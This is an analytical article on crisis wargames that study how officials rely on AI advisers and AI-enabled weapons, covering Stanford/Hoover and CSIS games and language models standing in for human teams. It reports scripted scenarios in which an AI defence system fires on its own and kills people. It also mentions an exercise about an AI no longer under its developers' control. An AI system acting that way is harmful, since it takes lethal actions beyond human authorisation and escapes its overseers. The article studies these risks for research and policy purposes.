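# Wargames that test how leaders decide with and about AI in a crisis

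## What a wargame of AI-assisted decisions is

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which people make decisions and face the consequences, without real forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) begins its history of wargames in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres as a *Kriegsspiel* (German for wargame). Most armed forces have since used some version of it to train officers and plan. The U.S. Army War College alone ran about seven or eight wargames a year, according to its *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015).

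Organisers now also include AI in these games because armed forces have begun to use it in command posts. It is usually a decision-support system, software that gives a person assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that US Central Command used one such system, Maven, extensively in the war against Iran, and that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days this used to take. Commanders who use such a system have to judge how far to trust it, often with little time to check it. Researchers cannot start a real crisis to study how well commanders do this, so they observe them in a simulated one.

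### One turn, from briefing to debrief

Definitions of a wargame vary, and the differences matter once software can make decisions too. In 2017, NATO officially defined a wargame as a simulation of a military operation, by whatever means, under specific rules and procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence declined to use this definition because it left out the players' decisions. The newer *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, puts decisions first. It describes a wargame as people making decisions, some form of friction making those decisions hard, and the players then having to respond to what follows.

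Play normally runs in turns. Suppose six officials play the crisis cabinet of a country whose neighbour has massed ships near a disputed island. The organisers first brief the players on their roles, their country's goals and forces, and the software adviser they can consult, perhaps including how often it has been right in tests. The organisers then introduce an inject, which is a new event or piece of information added during play. In this example, it is a report that a coastguard vessel has gone silent. The adviser rates an attack as likely and recommends sending two frigates.

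The cabinet argues and hands in an order before its time runs out. A facilitator sits with the team to keep it on time and within the rules. Analysts take notes on the argument as well as the order. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises planning for at least one or two analysts per team.

Next the umpires adjudicate, or decide what results from the players' moves. For example, the frigates might arrive to find that the vessel had an engine-room fire, while the neighbour, having watched them leave port, has put its aircraft on alert. The cabinet would then start the next turn in a worse crisis that it partly caused, having seen its adviser get something wrong. A one-off questionnaire can't easily reproduce this situation.

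After the last turn, the organisers hold a debrief in which players explain what they did. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, regard this as essential to the analysis, since much of a game's value lies in how and why players reached a decision. The debrief matters even more when players have an AI adviser, because an order that matches the AI's recommendation looks the same in the log whether the players trusted the software or had already made up their minds.

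Wargames settle the outcomes of moves in several ways. In "free" Kriegsspiel, an expert or a panel judges the outcome, while "rigid" Kriegsspiel uses rules and mathematical tables. Some games use a computer model, and in a matrix game the players themselves agree on how likely an action is to succeed. For most purposes, the choice depends on what the players will find credible. A game that tests reliance on AI also needs someone to fix the relevant facts beforehand, such as that the vessel had a fire. If the umpires invent those facts during play, the AI adviser may have been neither right nor wrong when the players had to decide.

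### Games that teach, explore or test

A game can have more than one purpose, but its designers usually have to put one first. In a 1966 text for the US Naval War College that the UK Ministry of Defence still quotes, Francis McHugh separated games that give commanders decision-making *experience* from games that give them decision-making *information*. Teaching games are the first kind, since students learn from their mistakes even if nobody records them.

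Among games played for information, Panda and Reddie distinguish exploratory games, which examine a new problem such as a possible crisis in the Taiwan Strait, from games that organisers run many times to draw inferences. An exploratory game might run once, with senior people, and raise a question nobody had thought to ask. It can't show that the AI caused anything, because there is no second game without the AI to compare it with.

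An experimental wargame provides that comparison. Organisers run it many times, changing conditions in a controlled way so that they can trace differences in decisions to a cause. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) gives the example of varying whether players have AI decision support, and describes how researchers simplify the mechanics to make dozens or even hundreds of playthroughs practical. Each group of players that gets its own version of the scenario or the AI is called an arm of the experiment.

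NATO Allied Command Transformation lists irreproducibility as a basic limitation of wargames, since no two groups of people decide alike, and warns that chasing numbers can distract from the players' decisions. Experimental wargamers accept that groups vary, but try to average over the differences. That seems right in principle, though it needs far more players than most organisers can recruit, and simplifying the game makes it less like a real command post.

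Tabletop exercises are often called wargames too. In a tabletop exercise, participants say in a facilitated discussion how they would respond to a scenario as it unfolds. The organisers may introduce new events, called injects, but usually nobody adjudicates the responses, so participants may not face the consequences of a bad answer. The distinction is not sharp, since NATO Allied Command Transformation counts the "seminar" game, a structured discussion with no formal adjudication, as the loosest kind of wargame. How to read the evidence from an event depends on whether players faced the consequences of their choices, whatever the organisers called it.

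A wargame can use a computer simulation, for example to work out for the umpires how many aircraft survive a raid. But if software also makes all the decisions, NATO Allied Command Transformation classes the activity as computer analysis, not a wargame.

### Proud Prophet and the claim that a game changed policy

The usual example of a game that changed leaders' views is Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 American game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. It involved no AI. Rautenbach writes that it shocked its participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

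Frank Jones, a fellow of the U.S. Army War College, reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. Several hundred people took part in twelve days of round-the-clock play, spread across seven weeks from 13 June. The economist Thomas Schelling directed the umpires. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the top decisions through stand-ins. The Soviet side opened with a biological attack on Bonn, which NATO needed four days to trace. When Warsaw Pact forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The plans assumed the Soviets would then stop and accept a ceasefire, but the Soviet players fired back in kind, and the strikes grew. Both sides explained themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. The game ended in general nuclear war,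 with half a billion simulated deaths.

Most of the evidence that the game changed anyone's mind comes from two insiders. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, reports that Weinberger and Vessey threw out several strategic concepts afterwards, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing on signs of an incoming attack, before it lands). Phillip Karber helped to create the game and stood in for Weinberger during it. Both men were well placed to know, but both had reason to think the game important. The Defense Department has declassified the after-action report only with heavy redactions, and according to War Room, the public version lacks the findings and their real-world implications.

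Other things also influenced policy that year. President Reagan's missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, did not result from Proud Prophet, though popular accounts sometimes say it did. *Interview of George Keyworth* (Rhodes, 1983), a conversation about the programme's origins, dates Reagan's address to the nation to 23 March, before the game. In a 1988 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane recalled passing on reports of Soviet fears from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB defector, in many discussions throughout 1983. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, McFarlane and other officials believed that learning how frightened the Soviet leadership might be helped turn Reagan towards diplomacy.

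It is believable that the game shook Weinberger, and two people close to him say it did. The evidence that it changed US policy is much weaker. A dated document in which an official changed a plan and gave the game as the reason would strengthen that evidence a lot, but none is public.

### The places AI can take in a game

AI can appear in a wargame as an adviser, a weapon, a player or the crisis itself, and these roles produce quite different evidence.

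In a wargame of AI-assisted decisions, a software adviser makes recommendations and the players choose what to do. This is the most direct setting for studying reliance on AI, because each recommendation produces a record of what the software advised, what the team did and, if the organisers fixed the right answer in advance, whether each was right.

With a weapon, the players decide how much authority to hand over before they know what it will do with it. They may insist on a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before the system takes it, or they may let it fire by itself under set conditions. The interesting data are how much they delegate and what they do after the weapon has acted without an order from anyone in the room. In some scenarios the weapon belongs to the other side, and the players have to guess whether a person or a machine was behind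 an attack.

When the AI is a player, it takes a seat that a person would otherwise fill, such as the rival leader's. If it takes every seat, the game has no human decisions to study. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat such contests between language models (AI systems that produce text) as wargaming, because the data describe the models, not the people who would run a crisis.

Lastly, the crisis can be an AI failure. For example, ministers may have to decide what to do about a system that is no longer under its developers' control. Such a game can test whether a government knows whom to call, but it doesn't measure reliance on AI advice unless the ministers also have an AI adviser.

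Organisers also use AI to prepare wargames. War Room (2026) describes language models that write detailed scenarios for the Army War College's games. This changes how much work preparation takes, but players need not interact with the software.

The "AI" in any of these places may be a working system or a script that the organisers wrote. With a script, the organisers know exactly which advice is wrong and can give every team the same wrong advice at the same moment. A working system lets them see how people cope with the errors that real software makes, though those errors are harder to plan for.

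### How organisers put players under pressure

NATO Allied Command Transformation uses the word "friction" for whatever makes the decision in a wargame hard, including an active opponent, scarce resources, scripted injects and incomplete or conflicting information. If players had unlimited time and complete information, most could check an adviser's work, and the game would show little about a crisis.

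Several of these directly affect how people use AI. A time limit makes the AI's recommendation harder to check, so it becomes easier to just accept it. Missing information leaves the players with little to check it against. When reports conflict, for example because a human intelligence officer contradicts the software, the team has to decide which to believe, and the players reveal their reasons as they argue. Organisers raise the stakes through the scenario, for example by making a wrong order likely to start a war, and through adjudication, which makes the players deal with the results of their decisions.

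Organisers try to keep players from fearing that others will judge them for a wrong decision. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that this fear makes some players refuse to decide at all, and it asks for a "safe-to-fail" setting in which a mistake has no consequences for the player outside the game. Weinberger kept his involvement secret in 1983 for a similar reason, because he expected people to play differently if they knew about it. Similarly, an officer whose superior has championed a new AI tool may accept its advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

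In an experimental game, the groups being compared must also differ only in the factor being tested. If one group gets an AI adviser and also a shorter deadline, the organisers can't tell which of the two changed the decisions.

### Overreliance, underreliance and a worked example

Overreliance means accepting AI advice more than its accuracy warrants. It is clearest when people follow wrong advice. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is good enough to use. Both terms describe behaviour, and psychologists have separate names for the tendencies that can lead to it.

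Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking and judgement. Kahn and colleagues describe the two kinds of error it produces. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's wrong advice, as when the cabinet sends its frigates to a ship that nobody attacked. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is reliable.

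Rejecting a machine's assessment can kill people, just as following one can. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. This was underreliance on the system, but not necessarily algorithm aversion, because a frightened crew might have dismissed a human analyst too.

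A person can trust an AI too much and too little in the same afternoon, so the two mistakes are not just opposite ends of a single scale. A small invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. A leader accepts 88 of them, 76 right and 12 wrong, so her acceptance rate is 88%. She rejected 4 of the 80 right recommendations, so her underreliance rate is 5%. She accepted 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so her overreliance rate is 60%.

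The acceptance rate does not show either figure. An observer who knew only that the adviser was 80% accurate and that the leader accepted 88% of its advice might think her slightly too trusting, when in fact she missed most of its errors. Other leaders could have the same 88% acceptance rate but accept very different shares of the right and wrong advice. The last column assumes a choice between two options, so rejecting wrong advice means deciding correctly.

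| Leader | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Acceptance | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader above | 76 | 12 | 88% | 5% | 60% | 84 |
| A sharper one | 80 | 8 | 88% | 0% | 40% | 92 |
| A worse one | 68 | 20 | 88% | 15% | 100% | 68 |

In symbols, let $p$ be the share of advice that is right, $u$ the underreliance rate and $o$ the overreliance rate. The acceptance rate is then

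$$A = p(1-u) + (1-p)\,o$$

which here gives $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.88$. Knowing $A$ and $p$ leaves one equation with two unknowns. In this example an acceptance rate of 88% is compatible with any overreliance rate from 40% to 100%.

The last column measures the joint result of the human-machine team, meaning the people and AI systems that produce a decision together. The adviser alone would have been right 80 times. The team makes 4 more correct decisions than that with the first leader and 12 fewer with the worst one.

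Even the separated rates need careful interpretation. A leader who cannot tell good advice from bad, and who would be right only 60 times in 100 unaided, does best to accept everything from an AI that is right more often than she is. Her overreliance rate would then be 100%. To call this a failure, researchers need to know how she decides without the AI and whether she had any means of spotting its errors. They can learn how she decides unaided by asking for a decision before showing the advice, which also separates people who changed their minds from people who agreed all along.

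Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool may therefore leave its users less ready for its failures, and it also gives organisers fewer failures to observe. At 80% accuracy, a game with five recommendations contains one wrong one on average, so organisers have a practical reason to plant errors.

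All 100 cases in the example begin with a recommendation, so they can contain commission errors but not omission errors. To test for omission errors, the organisers have to script an attack that the system misses and see whether any player notices it.

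## A US–China crisis game with an AI-enabled weapon

Researchers at Stanford University built a wargame in which officials decide how much control over a naval force's defences to give to an AI. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on 107 players from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government, in 21 teams. A fuller version from October 2024 covers 214 national security experts in 48 teams. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas), a record in the archive of Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes what appears to be the same game, with sessions from 8 August 2023 to 19 November 2024.

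### The crisis and the weapon

The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the slides for a session that August, set the crisis in 2026. The players acted as deputy cabinet officials, who prepare decisions for the President. The six roles included the deputy secretaries of defense and state, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific.

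In the scenario, the United States announces new missiles for Taiwan and up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers to help the island use them. China responds with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. The US Navy sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and the Chinese coast guard orders them to leave. Chinese maritime militia boats, crewed partly by fishermen, manoeuvre dangerously close to the American ships while Chinese fighter jets fly overhead and lock their missile systems onto the ships.

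Then a US destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port. The militia boats crowd it, and when a helicopter brings extra security personnel, the militia shoot at it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt. The American commander decides not to shoot back, but asks for permission to switch on a new AI-enabled defence system.

The system links all the defences of the strike group, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can work with a human in the loop or run by itself. According to the slides, running it by itself increases combat effectiveness by 25–30% because it can engage targets faster.

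The organisers gave the players good reasons to want that speed, telling them that the crews were overloaded and that the existing human-operated defences were too slow. The President also set three priorities, in order: protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China. A team that followed this ranking strictly would accept some risk of escalation to keep sailors alive.

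### Move one: how much authority to hand over

Before the teams chose, the researchers randomly varied what each team was told about the system's accuracy and its crew's training. Some teams were told that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, and others that the figure was 95–99%. Some were told that the crew was well trained, and others that only part of it had hands-on training. The combinations produced four experimental groups.

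The training variation changed both the crew's training and the system's testing, so the game could not have separated their effects. Teams that heard the crew was well trained also heard that testers had evaluated the system in high-stress conditions much like the current ones, while the other teams heard only of basic evaluation in simulation.

Each team then discussed the crisis, wrote down the outcome it wanted and ticked as many of seven orders as it liked. The researchers later classed each order as aggressive or de-escalatory:

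| Order | Class |
|---|---|
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the strike group with any weapon the commander thinks fit | Aggressive |
| AI picks the targets and fires | Aggressive |
| AI picks the targets, a human fires | Aggressive |
| A human picks the targets and fires | Aggressive |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire without the President's approval | De-escalatory |
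| Hold fire at all costs | De-escalatory |

Three of these orders set the AI's authority over the automated defences as a whole, from full control to none. A team might have wanted automatic fire against incoming missiles and human control over any shot at a fishing boat, but the form did not offer that option.

The stated accuracy also did not separate false alarms, in which the system mistakes a harmless boat for an attacker, from missed attacks. A team weighing the President's priorities needed to know which mistake was more common, because a false alarm threatens his third priority and a missed attack threatens his first.

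The figure is also a rate per assessment, and the system would make a lot of assessments. The second move mentions hundreds of incidents in three days. Suppose that the system makes 300 independent assessments and gets each one right with probability 0.99. The chance of at least one mistake is then

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

At 95% accuracy, the expected number of mistakes is about 15, and at 70% it is about 90. Many of these would not lead to a shot, and accuracy at sea could differ from accuracy in tests. Still, even the teams with the 99% accurate version should have expected it to get something wrong during the week they were planning for, and would have been mistaken to conclude from that figure that an accident was unlikely.

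### Move two: the same accident for everyone

The President then switched the system to fully automatic fire, regardless of what the team had recommended. Three days later, a destroyer in the AI-run network fired on militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. People on Chinese social media called the dead fishermen heroes and demanded that their government punish the United States. America's allies kept quiet and waited to see what Washington would do.

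The researchers then randomly varied China's behavior as well. Some teams faced a China that wanted to change the status quo. Xi Jinping had said in a secret speech that the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and China had declared the surrounding seas its internal waters and moved to regulate all flights to and from the island. Other teams faced a China that condemned the shooting and announced live-fire exercises, but also called for calm and made no new military deployments. The calmer version is inconsistent about Chinese maritime forces. They are still operating close to the carrier in one passage, but the militia and coast guard boats are withdrawing in a later one.

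The teams wrote a response plan and again ticked as many options as they liked, this time from a list of 14. Four concerned military action: a general heading and, under it, deterring, attacking and defending. The others were calling up reserves or a draft, increasing defence production, diplomacy, economic punishment, economic incentives, special operations, information operations, foreign intelligence, domestic intelligence and cyber operations. The game ended without anyone adjudicating the response, so the teams never learned whether it would have calmed China or started a war.

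The researchers had 21 yes-or-no choices per team, plus the written plans. Players also filled in surveys before and after the game about their expertise, age, gender and education. According to the Hoover Institution's notice for a session on 9 August 2023, the pre-game survey also covered their views on China's role in the world and on advanced technology in military affairs. These answers are useful because a player who already distrusts military AI may keep a human in control whatever accuracy the organisers state.

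### What the human teams chose

For the 21-team sample, Lamparth and colleagues report that China's behaviour changed the teams' responses in move two and that the crew's training had no effect in move one. They also report no effect for stated accuracy, though they saw a tendency that was too uncertain to count as a finding at the 95% confidence level. Their table does not give the size of the effects.

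Only about ten of the 21 teams received each accuracy description, so any difference would be hard to detect unless it was very large. The data fit a moderate effect about as well as no effect, so they don't show that national security experts ignore how accurate a weapon is. The one variation with a clear effect concerned the opponent's intentions, which seems telling because officials like these spend their careers thinking about them. But that variation came in a different move with different options, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of whether the players cared more about China than about the weapon.

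Lamparth and colleagues do not say in the text how many human teams chose each level of AI authority. They mainly compare the human choices with those of language models in the same game. Human teams were less likely than GPT-3.5 to let the AI pick targets and fire, and less likely than GPT-4 to choose AI targeting with human firing. They were also less likely than the models to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. These comparisons do not show what share of American officials would let an AI fire by itself.

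The fuller version of *Human vs. Machine* reports that human teams that started out hawkish mostly stayed that way, while cautious teams were more divided. After an aggressive choice in move one, the probability of an aggressive choice in move two was 94% (95% confidence interval 86–100%). After a de-escalatory choice, it was 65% (50–78%).

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as aggressive. The researchers count 12 of the 14 options in move two as aggressive, including deterrence and collecting intelligence, so a team could hardly avoid picking one. In move one, they count a human choosing the target and firing as aggressive, just like an AI doing both, so the score doesn't distinguish teams that handed over control from teams that kept it. The researchers call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

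The game also does not show whether any team relied too much on the AI. The organisers told players that there were no right or wrong answers, which probably helped them speak freely. But measuring overreliance requires a standard for how much trust was warranted. For this weapon, that would mean estimating how many sailors its speed would save and how many fishermen its mistakes would kill. Without those estimates, a team's choice of automatic fire is a preference that an observer can disagree with but cannot call an error.

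### Language models playing the same teams

Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added GPT-4o in the fuller version. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have long been superseded, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would play. The method of comparison is still instructive, since people and models answered the same form after the same briefing.

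The researchers used a single model to simulate each whole team. They gave it the briefing and six players' backgrounds from the human surveys, then asked it to write the players' discussion, about 1,050 words per move, and fill in the form. They simulated ten teams under each of the eight combinations of accuracy, training and Chinese behaviour, for a total of 80 games per setup.

GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the 21 human teams on 13 of the 21 options, and GPT-4 showed none on 8. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as considerable agreement. That seems generous, especially for GPT-4, which differed from the human teams on most of the options. With so few human teams, a model could also choose an option much more or less often than people would and still count as agreeing with them.

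The same problem affects the result on accuracy. Both models' choices changed by a statistically significant amount when the stated accuracy changed, while the human teams showed only a tendency. With 80 games per model but only 21 human teams, this pattern could have appeared even if people and models responded equally strongly, so it doesn't show that the models were more sensitive to accuracy.

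The evidence for differences between the models is stronger. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to set the weapon to fire automatically (by 19 percentage points, 95% interval 10 to 28), order ships to fire at Chinese vessels (23 points, 14 to 32), and call up reserves or start a draft (52 points, 39 to 65). GPT-4 was more likely to choose a defensive military posture (42 points, 27 to 57) and cyber operations (31 points, 20 to 42). A government using a model to predict what its officials would do would have got noticeably different answers from these two products of the same company.

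When the briefing included the President's priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, by 17 points (7 to 28), and chose automatic fire more often, by 14 points (4 to 24). GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the hold-fire orders, by 24 points each. One of the priorities was to avoid escalation, but it came last, and the models may have given more weight to protecting American lives. Every human team got the priorities, so the experiment can't show whether people would have shifted in the same way. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports a similar result from its own small test, where AI players avoided escalation until one side got an explicit objective.

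In the simulated discussions, each player spoke almost exactly once, in a short statement, and rarely disagreed with anyone. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. Even so, the models chose more aggressive options when they simulated a discussion than when they filled in the form directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level of aggressiveness, but GPT-4o tended to exceed it, and all three selected more options than people did.

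No model's choices changed significantly when the researchers described every member of a team as an aggressive sociopath instead of a strict pacifist. This is the most damaging result for anyone who wants to replace human players with these models, because people's backgrounds and temperaments are a large part of what a wargame studies.

GPT-4 came closest to the human teams in consistency between the two moves, with probabilities of 99% after an aggressive choice and 73% after a de-escalatory one. GPT-3.5 had probabilities of 98% and 85%, and GPT-4o had 100% and 86%. Even so, a planner can learn little from an average that looks human if the model plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way. Panda and Reddie's warning that such games produce data about models seems right for these three, and comparison with the human teams revealed the gap.

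### A later session with players as Chinese commanders

Hoover has since run the game from the Chinese side. The journalist Joshua Keating took part in a session in autumn 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, published by the news site Vox on 4 June 2026. According to Keating (2026), the players were political staffers from both parties and China specialists, who met in Washington. They played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, the body that commands its armed forces, and had to advise President Xi.

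The crisis mirrored the American one. US ships were closing in, a Chinese militia boat had fired on an American helicopter, and the Chinese naval commander wanted to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship. The organisers told the players that the hub had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, Keating's group recommended using it with a human in the loop.

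A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned, fired on a US vessel and killed Americans. The US Navy began joint patrols with Taiwan, and Chinese intelligence reported that the American president was close to declaring a formal alliance with the island.

Keating reports that all the groups kept a human in the loop, despite the assurances about the system's reliability and however dangerous the crisis became. This is the clearest public description of what players in this series chose, but it is one journalist's account of one session. He doesn't say how many groups there were, and he had agreed not to name or quote the other players. The players were Americans guessing how Chinese commanders would think, and officers in the People's Liberation Army might choose differently.

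His account does not explain how the system fired if it needed a final order from a person. In the published American version, the President overrules the team and selects automatic fire. If the same thing happened in Keating's session, the players' caution failed because their leader ignored it. Alternatively, a person in the loop could have approved a bad target, which would be a commission error, or the software could have fired without any order, which would be an engineering failure.

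Each of these would call for a different remedy. Better training might help an operator who approves bad targets, but it would not stop software from firing without permission. Keating writes that his group was "not cautious enough, as it turned out", but the organisers had written the malfunction into the game beforehand, so it is not evidence that human control fails.

### Judgement or reaction

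Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, said in a Hoover Institution interview that consequences are one of the defining features of a wargame. In the published game, the accident happens after the players decide, whatever they choose. The archive's record of an earlier game by Schneider, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, uses the term "fixed adjudication" for scripted outcomes of this kind, which the organisers settle before play begins.

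Giving every team the same accident, whether or not it chose automatic fire, lets the researchers isolate the effect of China's behaviour. If only the teams that chose automatic fire had an accident, a harsh response in move two could come from the accident or from the team's existing views, since those teams would probably also be more hawkish. It also produces data on a rare event from every team, which matters when senior people are hard to recruit.

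The drawback is that the game cannot test the quality of the decision in move one. Teams face the same deadly accident whether they insisted on human control or asked for automatic fire, so they learn nothing about the effects of their choice. Move one shows how much authority a team says it would delegate, given a description of the weapon. Move two shows how the team responds to the accident, which it may have tried to prevent. Both are useful to know, and responding well to an accident also takes judgement.

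The two teams may react differently, though. Players who recommended automatic fire could feel responsible for the deaths and try to justify the shooting, or they could be quicker to apologise. Players whom the President overruled have less to defend. The researchers could look for such a difference in their records, but they did not assign those choices at random, so they could not be sure what caused it.

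The published design also has no arm in which a sailor makes the mistake, so it cannot show whether officials respond differently to deaths caused by an AI than to deaths caused by human error. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* criticises most wargames billed as analytic for lacking adequate control baselines and statistics. The Stanford researchers did better on randomisation and on reporting uncertainty, but they left out this comparison. They could add it and still keep the accident fixed by telling some teams that the AI fired by itself, others that an officer approved its target, and others that a sailor fired without any AI.

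To test the decision to delegate, the organisers would have to let that decision affect the outcome. An umpire could draw the outcome from odds based on the team's setting and the stated accuracy. Automatic fire would then be more likely to kill fishermen, and human control would be more likely to let a missile through while an officer hesitates. This would need many more teams and the false-alarm and missed-attack rates that the briefing left out.

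It would also correct a bias in the current script. Both the published game and the session Keating describes penalize teams for using the weapon, but neither shows sailors dying because a person took too long to approve a shot, though the briefing's claim about speed implies that this would happen. A team that trusts the system too little will therefore never learn that from playing.

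## Crisis games about AI in a rival's forces and nuclear command

In the Stanford game, the AI belonged to the players' own side, and they could read its test results. In a real crisis, leaders would also face an opponent's AI, and they might know very little about it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two exercises on this problem in early 2023. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people played, all with at least ten years of national security experience.

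### A rival whose AI is known or unknown

The players advised Green State, a nuclear power. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their existing views of China or the United States.

The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Both received the same account of the crisis, the same military balance and the same goals, which were to deter Purple State and avoid a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI differed. The informed group knew the extent of that AI and that the two sides were about equal. The uninformed group knew that Purple State had AI but not how it used the AI.

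Purple State's moves followed a script, though the players didn't know this. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most escalatory). In the second round, Purple State fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green State's military advisers. In the third, it struck Green State's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

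After each of these attacks, players chose a military response. They also chose which part of Purple State's "battle network" to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. Finally, they rated how far their response might push Purple State, from no risk at all to a large nuclear attack on civilians. CSIS then compared the two groups:

| Round | What CSIS compared | Statistically significant difference? |
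|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options | No |
| 1 | How escalatory the chosen options were | No |
| 2 and 3 | Part of the rival's network to target | No |
| 2 | Expected risk of nuclear escalation | No |
| 3 | Expected risk of nuclear escalation | No |
| 3 | Strength of the conventional military response | Yes, stronger in the uninformed group |

The main text does not name the statistical test or give p-values. CSIS concludes that differences in AI capability had "no observable effect on strategy", and that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

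That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Purple State had AI in both groups, so the game compared players who knew about a rival's AI with players who didn't. If the AI had made both groups more aggressive by the same amount, CSIS would have found no difference between them. Testing whether a rival's AI causes escalation requires a third group that faces a rival without AI. CSIS recommends adding such a group in future games, along with one that faces a rival with more AI.

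### What a game with 29 players can rule out

The game's finding of "no observable effect" is weak evidence that the effect was small, because the game would probably have missed a moderate one.

Suppose that each group had 14.5 players on average, and that exactly half of each group chose some option. The observed difference would be zero. The margin of error on that zero, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be

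$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{14.5}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{14.5}}\approx 0.36$$

The true difference could then be as large as 36 percentage points in either direction. The game would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about as large as 25% of one group against 75% of the other. If the true shares were 40% and 60%, a difference that would matter a lot in a nuclear crisis, the game would miss it about four times in five. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 190 players per group. The average escalation score carries more information than a yes-or-no choice, but the groups would still have to differ by about one standard deviation for the same 80% chance of detection.

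These calculations are also generous because they assume that the players decided independently, when they had discussed the crisis with the others in their room. One persuasive person could have changed several answers. If each exercise had one room per group, CSIS observed only four separate discussions.

There is some evidence, though, that the two groups differed in the first round. Level 3 options made up 36% of the informed group's choices (14) and 60% of the uninformed group's (23). The informed group chose the mildest options 10 times and the uninformed group 4 times. CSIS suggests that players who didn't know how Purple State used AI were probing it with medium-strength signals.

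This might be right. A simple test that treated every choice as independent would put the level 3 difference close to the conventional threshold for significance. But each player made three choices, so the choices may not be independent, and looking for a gap at six levels gives a good chance of finding one. The percentages also imply about 39 choices, or 13 players, per group, which accounts for only 26 of the 29 players. The pattern is a good reason to run another game and not to conclude from the overall result that AI made no difference.

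The one significant result needs similar caution. CSIS made at least six comparisons. If the groups did not really differ on anything, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would have a $1-0.95^6$, or about 26%, chance of producing at least one false positive. Also, only a big gap can reach significance in such a small game, so a significant gap probably overstates the real one.

The players' explanations still give some reason to take this result seriously. The informed group preferred limited strikes, which it hoped would leave Purple State a way out. The uninformed group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", and CSIS describes its stronger response as a way to make up for missing intelligence. People who can't tell how an opponent will react might plausibly decide to hit its weapons first.

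Confidence may be a danger as well as ignorance. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargame study of cyber operations against nuclear command systems, stresses confidence and perhaps misplaced certainty, rather than uncertainty and fear, as routes to escalation. In the CSIS games, the informed group's estimate of the rival's AI was presumably correct. A group with a confident but wrong estimate might have behaved worse than either actual group, and no government can be sure that its own estimate is correct.

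### What the CSIS players talked about

Players raised ideas in discussion that they could not record by choosing from the menu. In the first round, players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region. Some then worried that Purple State's automated warning systems would wrongly flag this as preparation to attack. They proposed using diplomats to explain the move directly to human leaders, so that nobody had to rely on software to interpret it.

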